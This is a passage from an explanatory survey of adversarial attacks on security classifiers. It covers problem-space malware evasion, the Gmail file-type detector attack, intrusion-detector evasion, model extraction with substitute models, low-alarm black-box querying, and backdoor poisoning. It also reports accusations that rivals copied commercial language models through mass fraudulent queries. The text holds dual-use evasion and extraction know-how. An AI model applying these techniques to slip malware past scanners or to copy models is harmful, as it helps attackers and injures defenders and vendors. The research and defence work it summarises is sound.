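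Programs range from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes, while an image classifier resizes or crops every picture to fit a fixed grid. Variable length makes attacks harder to program, but it can also help the attacker if the detector reads only part of each file. If someone hides malicious code near the end of a harmless 100-megabyte program and the detector keeps only the beginning, the infected and clean versions look identical to the detector. A program's behaviour may also depend on what it finds on the victim's computer, so the altered version has to work in every situation the malware might encounter.

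Every pixel in an image is equally easy to change, but security classifiers often combine several types of feature, some much easier to change than others. In an attack that Rosenberg's group published in 2018, adding text to the end of a malicious file was far easier than adding function calls, which required a purpose-built framework. A malware author may therefore prefer to change an easy feature with a small effect on the classifier's score rather than a difficult one with a large effect, and the gradient does not measure difficulty.

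Some security classifiers have no useful gradient. One common type, the tree ensemble, adds up the results of many short chains of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an address is longer than 60 characters. Changing the length from 70 to 71 leaves every answer the same, so the score doesn't move and the gradient is zero. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a tree ensemble that recognises phishing addresses and measured its accuracy, averaged over a range of change sizes. An attack that estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly left accuracy at 0.98, while an attack that searches at random lowered it to 0.36.

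### Four constraints on a working attack

Researchers call the step from altered features back to a real file the inverse feature-mapping problem. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave it a formal treatment. Let z be the actual file and φ the procedure that extracts its features, so that x = φ(z). A feature-space attack changes x, and a problem-space attack changes z. In slightly simplified form, the attacker looks for a series of changes T such that

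f(φ(T(z))) ≠ f(φ(z)),

where T also has to meet four constraints.

The first constraint limits T to the available transformations, the changes the attacker can make automatically. An attacker can set any pixel in a photograph to any valid value, but may be able to add code to a program without being able to remove it.

T must also preserve the behaviour that the attacker cares about. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues require the original and modified files to give the same result on every test in a chosen set. The reliability of a claim that malware "still works" therefore depends on the tests chosen.

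The altered file must be plausible, meaning that a person who inspects it would take it for an ordinary file of its kind. This is hard to check automatically, and in some studies human experts have judged it.

Finally, the attack must survive preprocessing, which is any cleaning the defender does before the model receives the file. If A is a cleaning step, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs, then A(T(z)) must equal T(z). For example, an attack that depends on code that never runs fails if the defender deletes that code.

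Pierazzi and colleagues used these constraints to compare eleven attacks, including their own attack on Android malware. The table covers three of them.

| | Photograph | Windows program with extra bytes at the end | Android app with code from other apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available changes | Any pixel, to any valid value | Adding bytes | Adding code |
| Preserved behaviour | A limit on the size of the change keeps the subject the same | The original code is untouched | The added code never runs |
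| Plausibility | The change is too small to see | Not considered | The code comes from real apps, and the altered app installs and starts |
| Preprocessing | Not considered | Fails if the defender removes redundant bytes | Designed to survive removal of redundant code |
| Unwanted feature changes | None | None | Yes |

The last row covers what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. An attacker who wants to change the features by δ usually ends up with x + δ + η, where η is everything else that had to change to keep the file valid. Suppose the help menu in the toy example only works if the program can also open web pages, and the detector gives that ability a weight of +0.5. Adding the menu then changes the score by −0.4 + 0.5 = +0.1, which makes the ransomware look more harmful. The attacker generally can't calculate η in advance, and the same piece of code may have different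 side effects in different programs.

Side effects, η, also influence whether an attack that succeeds on features in the laboratory still works as a real file. If the attacker has already made the features look as harmless as possible, turning them into a file can only make it look more malicious or leave it looking the same. If the features are only just on the harmless side of the decision boundary, η may push the file back across it or further into the harmless side.

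Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if some feature-space attack succeeds within the limits that the four constraints place on the features. In the toy example, the attacker can add c, d, both or neither. The score is 0.6 with c, 0.7 with d, 0.3 with both and 1.0 with neither. All four scores are above zero, so no permitted edit can succeed and there is no point in building the file. This conclusion depends on the list of permitted changes being complete. If the attacker found a way to hide the backup-deleting code from the feature extractor, b would become 0, and adding c and d would then bring the score to −0.3.

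The attack is guaranteed to exist if the attacker can also turn every permitted change in the features into a valid file. Digital images meet this condition because anyone can set each pixel independently, so an attacker who succeeds at stage 1 has little left to do in stage 2. For programs and network traffic, stage 2 is usually the harder part, and a paper that reports only altered feature values hasn't completed it.

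### Adding harmless code to Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues' own experiment shows that the difficulty can be overcome. They began with weaknesses in earlier attacks. One attack added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions, but a defender could remove these entries by looking for permissions that the app never uses. The 2018 attack by Rosenberg's group left traces that simple checks could find without machine learning. A third attack may have damaged the malware itself, which could explain why many of its altered apps failed.

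Pierazzi and colleagues instead took working pieces of code from harmless apps and added them to malicious ones. They attacked Drebin, the Android detector that adds up feature weights, and assumed the attacker knew all of those weights. For each of the 500 features that counted most strongly towards "harmless", they collected up to five pieces of code that would produce it. They put each piece into a nearly empty app to estimate its side effects, and discarded it if these outweighed the benefit. The attack program then chose pieces in order of their net effect until the malware's score fell below zero.

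The added code sits behind conditions that are always false, so it never runs and can't interfere with the malware. The conditions are complicated enough that an automatic analyser has difficulty detecting this. Early versions of the attack added suspiciously many permissions, so the researchers allowed each piece of code to add at most one permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

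The researchers trained and tested the detectors on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They produced an evasive version of every malicious app that their software could process, typically within minutes. The attack succeeded just as often against a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights over more features, although it had to change more features. The toy attacker failed because it had only two harmless features to add. Drebin had 10,000 features in this experiment, and hundreds of them could lower the score.

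The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-editing software crashed. The researchers checked the altered apps by installing and starting them on a simulated phone, which would reveal a broken app but wouldn't run every harmful function. The attack is at stage 2 because the team trained Drebin themselves and didn't attack a commercial product. They concluded that selling such a service to malware authors is a "realistic threat". The experiment supports the claim that a service could build the files, but its customers would also need to know or learn the weights of the detector they faced.

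### When the size of a change matters

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* gives two reasons why image researchers keep their changes small. Small changes are hard for viewers to notice, and they preserve the picture's correct label, which is whatever a person would call it. An attacker who paints a gibbon over a panda has not fooled a classifier that labels the result a gibbon. Neither reason usually applies to malware.

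A program is malware because of what it does, so if it still steals passwords after an attacker has changed a thousand of its bytes, it is still malware. Malware authors have long encrypted or rewritten their files so that each copy looks different, and a visitor to a web page won't see changes to its hidden comments, whether they affect ten bytes or a hundred. The number of changed bytes is useful for comparing defences and judging how fragile a model is, but it is little help in working out what would stop a criminal.

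Changes to malware or network traffic need to be plausible rather than small, and what counts as plausible depends on what a defender would find odd. Ten new permissions in an Android app may attract more attention than ten thousand bytes of unused code. When a paper on malware or network traffic reports success "within ε = 0.1", the limit usually comes from image research, and the paper needs to explain why a real attacker would stay within it.

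### Misrouting attachments in Gmail

The strongest evidence that a gradient attack can overcome these obstacles in a real product comes from the same 2025 study, in which researchers from Google and Google DeepMind attacked Gmail's malware scanning with the company's permission.

Thorough scanning takes too much time and computing power to run on every attachment, so Gmail first runs a fast scan for signatures of known malware. If that finds nothing, file-type detectors identify the file's type and send it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. One of these detectors is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of each file: the first 512, 512 from the middle and the last 512. Magika doesn't classify files as harmful or safe, but if it mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't designed to detect it.

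Google had released Magika as open-source software, including its parameters. The researchers suspected that Gmail used the same parameters, and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing the results with the public version's. Anyone could therefore download the model and calculate its gradients, which gave outsiders white-box access to part of a system they normally couldn't see. Magika's developers had said openly that they hadn't designed it to resist attacks, and had invited people to send them adversarial examples.

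Bytes are discrete, so the researchers adapted a method that Zou and colleagues had developed for attacking language models, which also work on discrete units. The attack program uses the gradient to find the bytes that matter most to the model's answer. It then tries replacement values for those bytes, keeps the change that most increases the model's error, and repeats. Every value it tries is a real byte, which avoids the problem of in-between values.

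The first test ignored whether the files would still open. It used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised, and changing five bytes fooled the model on 90% of them. The researchers then required the altered files to work, which meant that an operating system could still recognise the file's type, often from its opening bytes, and that the file's internal structure stayed intact. So they changed only bytes that a format leaves free, such as comments in a PDF or the names of files in a ZIP archive. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 bytes was enough for a 90% success rate, and with no limit on the number of bytes the attack always succeeded.

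Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, so an attacker can ignore the rest. Changing 13 bytes alters about 0.8% of what Magika reads, even in a file of several megabytes. This is similar to the proportion changed in other adversarial attacks.

Fooling Magika was not enough to get malware through Gmail. Gmail blocks files whose names end in ".exe" and appears to send files ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. To test the whole system, the researchers took one malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, removed the ending from its name, and altered its bytes so that both Magika and older file-type tools would misidentify it. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled, and it opened correctly on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. On other systems, the victim might have to restore the missing ending first.

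The 90% figure is therefore the rate at which Magika misidentified files, and the only evidence that the attack works against the whole system is one delivered PDF. The paper's abstract reports both results in one sentence, so readers could think that 90% of malware would reach Gmail users. One delivery is still enough for stage 3. The vendor's staff confirmed the delivery, and the attack used gradients, unlike the Cylance bypass.

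The researchers then looked for a defence that would let Google keep publishing Magika. The simplest option was to retrain the model from a different random starting point and keep the new parameters private. With ten changed bytes, attacks prepared on one model fooled the other only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the exact parameters. But an attacker who trained several models and looked for changes that fooled all of them could regain most of the lost success rate. Changing which parts of the file the model reads had the same weakness. Training on adversarial examples helped against small changes, but training against 15-byte changes reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

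The defence Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes before the model reads them, using a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes ten or more. The private model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can't predict how a small change to the file will alter the model's input. Even an attacker with the resources to train hundreds of imitation models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

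The 90% result with 13 bytes and the 20% result with 50 bytes are not directly comparable, because the first attacker had the model's parameters and the second did not. Much of the improvement comes from secrecy, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the key could succeed as before. Attackers can also change more than 50 bytes, since the researchers found that most common binary formats have room for more than a thousand free bytes near the beginning. They acknowledge that large changes, even random ones, can still fool the defended model. They claim only that the public version no longer gives attackers an advantage, which is a reasonable aim for one component of a larger system.

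### Network traffic

Network intrusion detectors are a harder target, mainly because the attacker sees so little of them. Many examine a summary record of each connection, called a flow, instead of the packets themselves. A flow contains measurements such as the connection's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction. The attacker controls some of the packets, but an outsider usually doesn't know which measurements the flow contains.

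elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, set out these difficulties as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into everything needed to reach it. To alter the record itself, the attacker would have to be inside the detection system. Altering packets is more realistic, but the attacker then has to predict how the changes will affect the record, keep the connection working and keep the traffic harmful. A packet with an incorrect length in its header never reaches the victim's software, because the receiving computer discards it. Altering the text of an attack on a database will probably make that attack fail.

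Many of the measurements are also beyond the attacker's control. The victim's computer determines the size and timing of its own replies. A yes-or-no flag that is already 1 can't go any higher. Unlike pixels, which can be changed independently, some measurements depend on others, so an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions.

Yet most research on attacking these detectors has altered the records, according to elShehaby and Matrawy. Rajhans and Khawarev did so in 2026 with three network datasets and the phishing addresses. Under the random search attack, the average accuracy of both types of tree ensemble on encrypted traffic fell from more than 0.99 to below 0.5. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that some of the altered records may describe impossible traffic. For example, a record might show 100 packets totalling 200 bytes,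 although every internet packet needs a header of at least 20 bytes.

They describe their figures as conservative upper bounds on how difficult a realistic attack would be, but the figures err in both directions, so they don't bound real attacks. Impossible records give the attacker too much freedom, which makes attacks look easier than they are. The limit on the size of each change makes them look harder, since a real attacker could exceed it. The phishing results are closer to reality, because whoever builds a phishing page chooses most of its address and contents.

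elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed papers published since 2022 to find attacks that might work in practice. They looked for methods that need no inside knowledge of the model and that alter actual traffic while keeping it valid and harmful. They discuss three, each with its own limitation.

Apruzzese and colleagues (2024) added between 1 and 100 random bytes of padding to packets sent from infected computers. The attacker needs no information about the detector but gets no feedback from it, and the padding sometimes made the traffic easier to detect. Ennaji and colleagues (2025) tried to infer a detector's behaviour from indirect signs such as response times and processor use. These signs also vary with network load and hardware, and to collect them the intruder must stay in the network for a long time and may be noticed.

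The third method, by Debicha and colleagues (2023), trains a substitute model and adjusts the duration, packet count and byte count of traffic from a botnet, a group of infected computers controlled by one operator. Attackers use substitutes against image models in a similar way. But according to elShehaby and Matrawy, the method assumes that the attacker has half of the real detector's training data, which an intruder is unlikely to collect by listening to traffic.

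Detectors also change over time. elShehaby and Matrawy trained three kinds of detector on a public collection of network records and retrained them daily with new data. Gradient attacks badly reduced the accuracy of all three when the attacker had the current model. When the attacker used gradients from the day before, accuracy returned to above 90%, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples.

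The Gmail study gives reason to doubt that retraining alone would work as well against a better attacker. In that study too, an attack on one version of the model often failed on another, until the attacker prepared it on several versions at once. elShehaby and Matrawy found that gradients from an outdated model are much less useful to an attacker, which is a real obstacle for an outsider who can't keep up with the updates. But they tested only attacks prepared on a single old model, over three days of data, so their result doesn't show how a retrained detector would cope with changes chosen to work on many models.

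The number of features also matters. In Goodfellow's arithmetic, an attack moves the score by ε × m × n, so it should move the score less when n, the number of features, is small. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, by the same two researchers, tested this on about 2,200 versions of an intrusion detector. Attacks were generally more successful against models with more layers and more features, up to the maximum of 123, though some models with 12 features were easier to fool than those with 30. A 12-feature model still labelled more than 99.5% of ordinary records correctly. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixels, so methods developed on images may be less effective on such short records. The paper's attacks also altered records directly, with full knowledge of the model, so they are all at stage 1.

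The word "impractical" in elShehaby and Matrawy's title suits gradient attacks by outsiders, who can't see the model or set the measurements they would need to control. It suits random padding less well, because padding takes almost no effort to try, and elShehaby and Matrawy say that all three methods could still become dangerous. Malware files are easier targets than network flows because a file often has free space that the attacker can fill.

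### Industrial systems

An attack on an industrial detector has to fit the physics of the plant as well as the rules of the network. Zizzo and colleagues' attack on the water-treatment detector prevented an alarm by altering recorded valve and pump signals. In a working plant, the attacker would have to change those signals on their way to the detector while the tank was overflowing. Someone with that much access may have simpler ways to hide an attack, such as replaying normal readings.

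Fooling a model may also fail to produce the physical result the attacker wants. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied machines that combine several models with rules for what to do next. Their example is a self-driving car that an attacker wants to stop. Making its camera detect an obstacle that isn't there may cause the car to brake, but a car with different settings will overtake the imaginary obstacle. If the trick fools the camera 80% of the time and the car brakes for 30% of the obstacles it detects, the attack makes the car brake only 24% of the time, although a laboratory test of the camera alone would show an 80% success rate.

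Choi and colleagues treat the attack as a series of choices, one for each state the machine can be in, such as keeping its lane, slowing down or parking. Their method calculates which action the attacker should try to cause in each state to reach the goal soonest. The best choice now can depend on how easy it will be to fool a different model later. If the attacker can easily deceive the models that the car uses while parking, the attacker may do better to make the car start parking, even if causing it to slow down would be just as easy. The same reasoning could apply to a factory with several sensors and controllers, but Choi and colleagues call their work preliminary and calculated attacks only for a simplified car. Neither their work nor the water-tank experiment shows whether anyone could evade a detector in a running plant.

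## What an attacker can learn by querying a security classifier

Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Drebin used the detector's exact weights, and the attack on Gmail relied on parameters Google had published. Most vendors keep their parameters secret, so an outsider has to infer what a model does from its outputs. With some services, an outsider can reconstruct the whole model from a few dozen outputs, while others return only a yes or no and block anyone who submits too many suspicious files.

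### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an attacker can recover some models exactly by solving equations. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, as the toy spam filter does, and then converts the total into a probability. With two features, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))).

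Suppose a spam filter uses this formula, where x₁ is the average number of sales words per sentence and x₂ is the average number of academic words per sentence. The attacker doesn't know the weights w₁ and w₂ or the constant b, called the bias. The filter returns a spam probability of 0.27 for the input (0, 0), 0.50 for (1, 0) and 0.12 for (0, 1).

The attacker can undo the conversion by calculating the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal the total inside the formula. For the three messages they are about −1, 0 and −2. The first message has no words that count, so its total is the bias, b, which is −1. One sales word per sentence raised the total by 1, so w₁ is 1, and one academic word per sentence lowered it by 1, so w₂ is −1. The attacker can then calculate, without sending another message, that one with three sales words per sentence has a total of 2 and a spam probability of 0.88.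 That message would need more than two academic words per sentence to bring its total below zero.

A logistic model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so an attacker can solve for them with d + 1 suitable queries. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues on models with two possible labels, copying a model took 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them together. Copying a small neural network took an average of 5,410 queries, and the copies were more than 99.9% accurate.

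Decision trees need another method, because their output jumps from one value to another instead of changing smoothly. A tree sends each input down a path of questions, and each path ends in a confidence value, such as 0.9137. If most of these values are different, they show which path an input took. Tramèr and colleagues worked out the questions by changing one feature at a time and watching for the value to change. One of their targets was a public spam classifier with 46 features. After 21,808 queries, some of which left features blank, their copy agreed with it on 99.7% of test records.

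The researchers also tested the attacks on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, but they copied models they had trained in their own accounts rather than any company's secret model. Copying a model that recognizes handwritten digits on Amazon took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents. For the spam classifier, they sent feature values instead of emails. The experiments show how much an attacker can learn from detailed answers, but a security product may not provide them.

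### What the attacker loses without a score

A vendor can return less information, but rounding the probabilities is not enough, since the toy attack worked with only two decimal places. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places made no difference to their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that uses only labels.

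Suppose the filter returns only "spam" for probabilities above 0.5 and "harmless" otherwise. It now labels all three messages harmless, so the attacker learns very little from them. Lowd and Meek had already published a way around this for models that add up weights. The attacker takes one input on each side of the dividing line and repeatedly tests the point halfway between them.

In the toy case, the attacker might find that (0, 0) is harmless and (4, 0) is spam. Testing (2, 0) gives "spam", so the dividing line crosses between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2. After nine such tests, each halving the interval, the attacker knows the crossing point to within 0.01, close to x₁ = 1. A second search with x₂ fixed at 1 finds the line at x₁ = 2. The line passes through (1, 0) and (2, 1), so its equation is x₁ − x₂ = 1.

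That took 18 tests instead of three queries, and it still doesn't give the parameters, because weights of 10 and −10 with a bias of −10 would produce the same labels. This doesn't matter to a spammer, who only needs to know where the line is.

The difference is larger for real models. To recover the same models, equation solving needed 41 queries and Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 on average. Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 label-only queries to copy small neural networks with several possible labels, and the copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test data.

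A delay makes this slower still, because each halfway test depends on the previous answer. If the filter's verdict takes a day to appear, the two searches take nine days even when run side by side. By then, a vendor that retrains daily, as elShehaby and Matrawy did with their intrusion detectors, may have changed its filter's decision boundary. The attacker could instead send 400 messages at once for each search, spaced 0.01 apart, and wait only one day, but would be much easier to notice.

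Some products return nothing to the sender, who has to infer the result from what happens next. If the malware contacts its operator, it got past the scanner. If it doesn't, the scanner may have blocked it, or the recipient may never have opened the attachment. Suppose one recipient in ten opens such attachments. If the attacker emails one recipient and the malware makes no contact, the attacker learns almost nothing about the scanner. With 50 recipients, the probability that none of them opened it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so no contact from any of the 50 copies is good evidence of a block. The attacker has then sent 50 emails to learn a single label, and any of them could end up with an investigator.

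Both methods also assume that the attacker can choose the feature values. A scanner accepts files and calculates the features itself, often by a secret procedure, so for every query the attacker must find a file that produces the intended values, which is the inverse feature-mapping problem. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Lowd and Meek's search fails under these conditions. In their tests on linear models, training an imitation worked about as well as before, but the only hidden step was a standard conversion of categories into numbers.

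### Substitute models and transfer

An attacker who sees only labels can still use them to train a substitute model, also called a surrogate. In what Tramèr and colleagues call adaptive retraining, the attacker then finds the inputs on which the substitute is least certain, has the target label them, and trains the substitute again. This concentrates the queries near the boundary between classes, where the labels are most informative. For linear models, 827 label-only queries were enough to make the substitute agree with the target over 99% of the time.

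The attacker can calculate gradients on the substitute and test any number of altered files on it without the vendor seeing them. This helps only if the attack transfers, meaning that an input that fools the substitute also fools the target. Attacks transfer because models trained for the same task often rely on the same features. If a spam filter gives "university" a weight of −3 and the substitute gives it −2.5, adding the word lowers the spam score on both. If the substitute also gives "invoice" a negative weight but the real filter gives it a weight of zero, a message that depends on that word will get past the substitute but not the real filter.

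*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three measures of a substitute model. Accuracy is how often the substitute gives the correct label. Fidelity is how often it gives the same label as the target, including when the target is wrong. Transferability is how often adversarial examples made for the substitute also fool the target. A company that wants a cheap replacement for a rival's product cares mostly about accuracy, while a malware author needs transferability.

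A substitute model does not always need high fidelity for its adversarial examples to transfer to the target. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot and colleagues, who aimed for only about 80% agreement with the deep networks they attacked and found that adversarial examples still transferred with high probability. High fidelity also doesn't guarantee transfer. Suppose a substitute agrees with a malware scanner on 990 of 1,000 files. If most of the files are easy to classify, the ten disagreements may include many of the borderline cases, and an evasive file usually has to pass through that region.

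### Copying antivirus products

Researchers have also studied copying most often in image models. Oliynyk and colleagues collected 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour, and 47 of them deal with image classifiers. By the time Rosenberg and colleagues published their survey in 2021, researchers had also used copying against security classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues had copied a spam classifier in 2016, and Rosenberg's group had used a substitute model to produce evasive malware.

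Commercial antivirus products are harder to copy than a single classifier because they combine several detection methods and usually return only a verdict. They must also keep false alarms very rare, since wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files would mean 1,000 false alarms on a computer with 100,000 of them. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, tested whether copying works under these conditions. They attacked publicly available malware classifiers and real antivirus products, choosing the most informative files to submit. Their best method also trained the substitute model on other data first.

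The best substitutes agreed with the stand-alone classifiers up to 99% of the time, after training on less than 4% as much data as the originals. For antivirus products, agreement also reached 99%, with fewer than 4,000 queries. Rigaki and Garcia then used the substitutes to alter malware. Some of it evaded the real targets, including the antivirus products, but it succeeded less often than malware altered by testing against the target itself. This evasion puts model extraction against antivirus products at stage 3.

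One possible reason is that an attacker can infer little from a verdict about what caused it. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), a byte-level study of antivirus verdicts, reports that fewer than 20 bytes typically determine the verdict on a one-megabyte program. A substitute trained on general file properties can agree with the product on nearly every file without learning which bytes matter. For example, a scanner might recognise a malware family by a short string, while the substitute has learned that the family's files are unusually small. An attacker who pads a file to fool the substitute leaves the string in place, so the scanner still catches it. *Breaking the Black Box* concludes that neither high agreement with the product nor success against a substitute shows that the attacker has found the product's actual decision boundary.

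Substitutes can still reduce the work. Rigaki and Garcia's *MEME vs PPO* reports on a program that trains a substitute while it learns to alter malware, so it can practise on the substitute between queries to the real target. Across four targets, its average evasion rate was 5% to 10% higher than that of a similar program without a substitute. The gain is useful but modest, and the program without a substitute also produced evasive malware.

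An attacker may not need to know much about the product. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) describes a black-box attack that inserts instructions with no effect into a program's code. The researchers tried it on five antivirus products with 1,000 malware samples. The success rate was 70.63% against Microsoft's product, 48.81% against McAfee, 36.00% against Comodo, 31.94% against ClamAV, an open-source scanner, and 11.29% against Kaspersky. Against three of the five, more than 90% of the successful files had changes in only one block of code.

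These are also stage 3 results. The best and worst products differed sixfold, so no single success rate describes "antivirus software". The researchers used only 1,000 samples because the products scanned files much more slowly than the laboratory detectors. A malware author with one program to disguise needs fewer scans, but has to consider what happens to each file that the product catches.

### Timing and electromagnetic traces

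An attacker can also use information that a computer leaks while it calculates an answer. Oliynyk and colleagues list four sources for these side-channel attacks: timing, use of the processor's fast memory (its cache), power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. These attacks can reveal a model's structure or its exact parameters, whereas most substitute models only imitate its behaviour.

Response time can reveal how many layers a network has. If each layer takes about two milliseconds and an answer takes ten, the network probably has five layers. Electromagnetic attacks can also reveal its weights, because a chip's emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. The attacker feeds in known inputs, records the emissions, and guesses several values for one weight. Each guess predicts how the emissions should change from one input to the next. The guess that best fits the recordings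 is probably correct, and the attacker moves on to the next weight.

This requires a sensor close to the chip, which rules out most attacks on a mail provider's servers. An attacker on the internet can measure only response times, which also vary with network traffic and the server's workload. Someone who buys antivirus software can run it on their own computer, but may find it easier to study the program directly, as Skylight's researchers did with Cylance. Side channels make more sense against a model sealed in hardware that the attacker owns or has stolen, such as a phone's face lock.

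### The cost of a flagged query

Research on black-box evasion usually counts an attack's queries and treats them all alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for security. A social media site will accept any number of holiday pictures, but a few pornographic ones may get the account suspended. They propose the formula

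cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the small cost of sending each one. Q_flagged is the number of queries the classifier labels as bad, and c_flagged is the additional cost of each flagged query, such as a lost account.

Existing attacks trigger many alarms. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of them on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and treated a query as flagged if the network gave the picture its original label. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. The most efficient attack, RayS, needed a median of 328 queries per picture, of which 244 were flagged. If a website closed an account after ten flagged uploads, disguising one picture would take 25 accounts.

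Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by searching differently. Suppose a scale of 100 steps runs from the forbidden picture to a version that the classifier accepts, with the dividing line somewhere in between. Repeatedly halving the interval finds the line in about seven queries, about half of which are flagged. Starting from the accepted end and moving one step at a time until a query is flagged may take almost 100 queries, but only one is flagged. Moving ten steps at a time and then going back over the last ten one by one takes at most 19 queries, with two flagged. The paper's title comes from the equivalent mathematical puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall without breaking many eggs.

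Debenedetti and colleagues used searches of this kind to reduce flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. A stealthy version of RayS made 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries than the original, but 2.1 to 3.4 times more accepted ones. It also evaded a commercial detector of pornographic images. Other attacks needed a much larger increase in accepted queries to become stealthy. Under a different measure of distance, the attack with the fewest flagged queries needed 350 to 1,400 times more accepted queries than its original version, which is worthwhile only if a flagged query is roughly 1,000 times as harmful to the attacker as an accepted one.

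These results come from images and may not carry over to malware. An attacker can change a picture gradually from forbidden to acceptable, and every version in between is a valid upload, but there is no such series of working programs between ransomware and a calculator. The attacker may also lose more than an account when a program is flagged. If the scanner sends the program to the vendor, analysts can write a signature for it before the attacker has used it, and all the work that went into it may be lost.

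The penalty for a flagged query, c_flagged, depends heavily on whether the product reports to its vendor. Rigaki and Garcia tested antivirus products with and without an internet connection, and warn that preparing malware directly against a connected product is slow and easy to detect. On a disconnected computer, c_flagged is close to zero because the vendor doesn't learn about the query. The attacker learns how the local scanner behaves, but it may behave differently when it can consult the vendor's servers.

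A substitute model is most valuable here, even though it is less effective than direct access. To train one, the attacker can submit malware that every vendor already knows. The attacker might lose some accounts after thousands of flagged queries, but those queries wouldn't reveal the new malware. The attacker prepares the new malware on the substitute and exposes it to the real product only when it is ready.

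### Copied language models

Companies have accused rivals of copying their commercial AI models by querying them on a large scale, but these were language models rather than security classifiers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude models.

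The method is closely related to distillation, an ordinary technique in which developers train a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Developers normally own both models. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that some forms of distillation need only the teacher's outputs, so they also work on someone else's model.

Language models were an easier target than antivirus products. Anyone can open an account and ask questions, and a request to solve an equation or fix a program looks the same whether it comes from a student or a competitor. In the formula above, almost every query costs only c₀ until the company notices a pattern across many accounts. The answers are also far more informative, because a scanner returns one of two labels, while a language model may return a page of worked reasoning that the copier can use directly as training material.

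Someone who copies a language model also gets a product to sell. Tramèr and colleagues observed in 2016 that a customer who planned to make enough paid queries would save money by copying the model first. Training a leading language model costs far more than training the small models in their experiments, so copying one could save much more. A malware author who copies a scanner has nothing to sell yet and still has to build malware that gets past the original.

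The accusations deserve some caution because they come from competitors of the accused, and outsiders can't easily check the account records those competitors hold. If the accusations are right, model extraction has reached stage 4 against commercial language models, and organisations will send enormous numbers of queries when the answers are valuable and the risk is low. That still wouldn't show that anyone has copied a security classifier in order to evade it, because a company copying a language model wants an accurate copy and can get one without ever finding an input that fools the original.

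## Poisoned training data and backdoors in security classifiers

Unlike copying a classifier, poisoning changes the original. A working backdoor would save an attacker a lot of effort, because the attacker could put the same trigger in many malicious files. But the attacker first has to get poisoned data into the training set, and the vendor has to train on it.

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) identified crowdsourced threat feeds as a way to get poisoned files into a malware detector's training data. A vendor needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good detector. Many vendors get some of them from these feeds, which are services such as VirusTotal where anyone can upload a file.

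### How an image backdoor works

An attacker planting a backdoor chooses a trigger, a share of the training data to poison, and a target label. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 photographs of road signs. The attacker adds 100 photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square stuck on them and labels them all "speed limit". The trigger is the yellow square, the poisoned share is about 1%, and the target label is "speed limit". The square appears only with that label, so the model reduces its loss by treating the square as strong evidence of a speed-limit sign.

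If F is the model without poisoning and F_b is the backdoored one, the attacker wants

F_b(x) = F(x) and F_b(x + trigger) = target label,

where x is any ordinary input.

The attack in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced image backdoors, depends on false labels. According to Severi and colleagues, it also assumes that the attacker either trains the model for the victim or publishes a ready-made model for others to adapt. Security companies usually train their own models, so neither assumption suits a malware detector.

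A threat feed labels each uploaded file using the verdicts of antivirus engines, so the uploader doesn't choose the label either. If the attacker uploaded ransomware carrying the trigger, the engines would probably flag it as harmful, and the model would learn to associate the trigger with malware.
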